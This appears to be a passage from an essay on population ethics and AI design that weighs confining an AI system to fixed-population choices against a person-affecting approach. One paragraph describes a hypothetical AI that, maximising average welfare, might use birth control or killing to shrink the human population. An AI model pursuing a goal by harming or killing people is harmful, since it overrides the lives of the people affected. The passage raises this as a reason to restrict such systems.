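### Confining AI to fixed-population choices

A developer could avoid Arrhenius's theorems by allowing an AI system to rank only options with the same population. If this meant exactly the same people, the system could rank almost no policies with effects beyond the next few decades. If it meant the same expected number of people, the system could still help with most everyday tasks and many public decisions, but it would have to leave decisions about fertility treatment, population policy, the prevention of human extinction and the creation of digital minds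 to others.

There is a good argument for forbidding a very powerful system to change population size. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an AI that can control the size of the human population. If it maximised total welfare, it would aim for as many people as possible, each with a life barely worth living. If it maximised average welfare at each moment, it would prefer a small population, and might use anything from birth control to killing to get one. This rule would exclude both plans.

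The rule would have to count everyone who ever lives, not just those alive at a given time. Suppose one person has a welfare of 10 a year and another has 2. Killing the second raises the average among the living from 6 to 10. But it lowers the average over whole lives, because both people still count and one of them loses years worth living. A system that treated the dead as having left the population would leave out this loss.

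The limit also leaves the excluded decisions to someone else. If a government asks whether to fund efforts to prevent a pandemic that could cause extinction, and the system declines to compare the options, officials must still choose. They might choose better without the system's ranking, but they would lose its help with questions outside population ethics, such as how well each measure would work.

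A developer might instead let the system answer but tell it to ignore effects on people who do not yet exist. The system would then be ranking options with different populations by a strict person-affecting view, so this is no longer a domain restriction. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for the idea behind that view is that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. The strict view implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to reject it for that reason, and Parfit calls it deeply mistaken.

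If the system ignored future people, it would also give no weight to suffering in the lives that are created. It would rank creating a million miserable digital minds equally with creating none, provided nobody now alive were affected. Many people who see no duty to create happy lives still think there is a strong duty not to create miserable ones, and some would accept large losses to existing humans to avoid creating them.
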